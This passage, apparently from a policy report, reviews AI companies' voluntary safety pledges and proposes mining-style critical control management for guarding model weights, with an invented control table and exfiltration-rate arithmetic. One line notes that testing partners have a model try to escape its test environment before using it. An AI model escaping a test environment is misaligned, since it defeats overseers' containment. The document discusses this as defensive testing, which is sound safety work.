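The White House accord of 29 September is the strongest of these, though its deadlines came later. In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would implement it by setting up internal safety teams and hiring outside auditors by 31 December 2026. That is a year before Illinois can require an audit, and anyone can check in January whether each company has named an auditor.

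Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so an auditor hired in December will start without a standard to judge the company against. If the companies help write the standards, they may choose ones they already meet. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that dismissed its auditor would risk bad publicity but no fine.

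Nvidia's inclusion raises Wang and colleagues' question about targeting. Nvidia develops AI models, but it matters mostly because it makes the chips the other companies use. A standard written for companies that train the most dangerous models might fit it badly.

Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call. According to The Next Web, they promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". A company that skips outside testing can say it was not appropriate. Shared warnings could be valuable, because Anthropic began the investigation that uncovered its own July incidents after reading OpenAI's disclosure. Google and Meta did not sign, so neither has promised under this agreement to give or act on such warnings.

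The "Pacing the Frontier" letter is a request, but it may have had more effect than either formal pledge. Its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed it within hours. Anthropic then called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for pacing AI development across the industry. Companies that cannot slow down alone have good reason to want such a mechanism, but the statement commits Anthropic to nothing specific until someone designs one.

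### Critical control management

None of these laws or pledges specifies which few controls a company must never let fail. Mining companies have a method for deciding this, called critical control management. The International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), an association of large mining companies, published a guide to it in 2015.

Suppose a mine's managers want to prevent a loaded truck from driving off the edge of a steep road. They list everything that helps, such as driver training, speed limits, warning signs, fatigue checks, and a bank of earth along the edge. They then ask how much the risk would rise if each one failed, and keep a short list of those that would raise it most. The earth bank would probably be on it, because it can stop a truck even when the driver is asleep.

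The mine then makes one named manager responsible for the earth bank and sets a standard that anyone can measure. In the United States, safety rules require the bank to be at least as high as the middle of the axle on the largest vehicle that usually uses the road. Somebody regularly measures the bank, and a signed form stating that the mine has a policy on earth banks would not count. The mine also decides in advance what to do if the bank is too low, such as closing the road until a crew has rebuilt it.

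The method deliberately keeps the list short, because a manager can inspect five controls in person but will check most of 200 on paper. The method also gives staff a reason to question safety work that is not on the list. Some of that work may still be useful; driver training, for example, may prevent many smaller accidents.

### Applying the method to model weights

For an AI company, the event to prevent could be the theft of a dangerous model's complete weights. The table gives an invented example with three critical controls.

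| Critical control | Owner | Standard | Check in the field | Response to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stray copies | Head of research computing | Every copy is on a register and an approved machine | Search all storage weekly; hide a dummy copy to test the search | Remove the copy, then find out who could have reached it |
| Few people with access | Head of security | At most 20 people, each approved in the past 90 days | Try a random sample of accounts that should no longer work | Suspend every account that lacks approval |
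| A slow way out | Head of networks | At most 10 gigabytes a day can leave the secure systems | Try to send out a large, harmless file | Close the connection until the limit works |

A company can derive the data limit from the size of the model. If the weights take up 2,000 gigabytes and the limit is 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 200 days to copy them, or 50 days if the thief could compress them to a quarter of their size. A company that might take 60 days to notice a steady leak should therefore lower the limit to about 8 gigabytes a day or learn to detect leaks sooner. Because the right limit depends on detection time, the company needs to test how long detection takes, which it might otherwise only guess.

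Security work is hard to reward because its results are hard to measure. Field checks help because planted tests give results every week. If a control fails 10% of the time and each check is independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 22 checks is 1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90%. A manager running weekly tests could complete those checks in less than six months.

OpenAI and Anthropic already use parts of this approach. OpenAI's monitoring rule has a measurable standard (30 minutes to raise an alert) and a response agreed in advance (stopping the run). Anthropic required each team in its April security effort to meet set criteria before returning to other work. It also now asks its testing partners to have the model try to escape a test environment before they use that environment. OpenAI's rule names several teams, whereas a mine would name one person, so in a crisis each team might wait for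 another to act.

The response to failure is the step most likely to break down. NASA's launch constraint before the Challenger accident failed at this step because the manager who imposed it could also waive it. An AI company could make the same mistake by letting the person responsible for the data limit suspend it during a busy launch. Waivers should need approval from someone not responsible for the launch date, and the board should see a list of the waivers.

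An outside auditor could also use such a table to repeat the field checks and report how many failed, instead of asking whether the company follows its framework. This would expose less than a full description of the company's security, because the company would not have to reveal how its detection systems work.

### Evidence from mining

Mining companies' own records are encouraging, but they are not enough to show whether the method works. Rio Tinto began introducing a programme of this kind across its mines in the mid-2010s, with workers and managers carrying out more than a million checks a year. It reported no deaths at the operations it managed from 2019 to 2023, but there were deaths in 2024, when a chartered plane carrying some of its workers crashed.

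Deaths across ICMM's members fell from about 50 a year in 2017 and 2018 to 33 in 2022, then rose to 42 in 2024. Membership changed over this period, and mines also bought safer vehicles and automated some dangerous work, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from critical control management. No company randomly assigned the method to some mines and not others, which would have shown its effect much more clearly.

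The engineer Sean Brady reviewed 47 accidental deaths in mines and quarries in Queensland, Australia, between 2000 and 2019. He found that most had ordinary causes, such as missing or ineffective controls, poor training and weak supervision. Many of the failed controls were rules and procedures that nobody had enforced. Field checks are designed to find such failures, so the review indirectly supports them, though it did not test whether they would have prevented these deaths.

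The most serious evidence against relying on the method comes from Brumadinho in Brazil. On 25 January 2019 a dam holding mining waste collapsed and killed 270 people, many of them in offices and a canteen directly below it. The dam belonged to Vale, an ICMM member. The German company TÜV SÜD, which Vale was paying, had certified it as stable only months before. With these deaths included, 2019 is by far the worst year in ICMM's recent figures, and a steady fall in ordinary accidents had not indicated the danger.

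The Brumadinho dam collapse is directly relevant to the audits that AI companies are about to buy. The dam had a safety standard, an owner and an outside check, but the check failed, and Vale had left workers and their canteen in the path of the mud. Moving the canteen would have protected them even if everyone was wrong about the dam. An AI company can similarly delay training a model whose theft would be disastrous until it can protect the weights.

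The security of model weights is also harder to verify than a dam or an earth bank, because a thief will look for whatever the company does not check. A register of approved copies will not catch an insider who copies slowly and knows which day the search runs. The company would need to vary its checks and pay skilled attackers to look for routes those checks miss.
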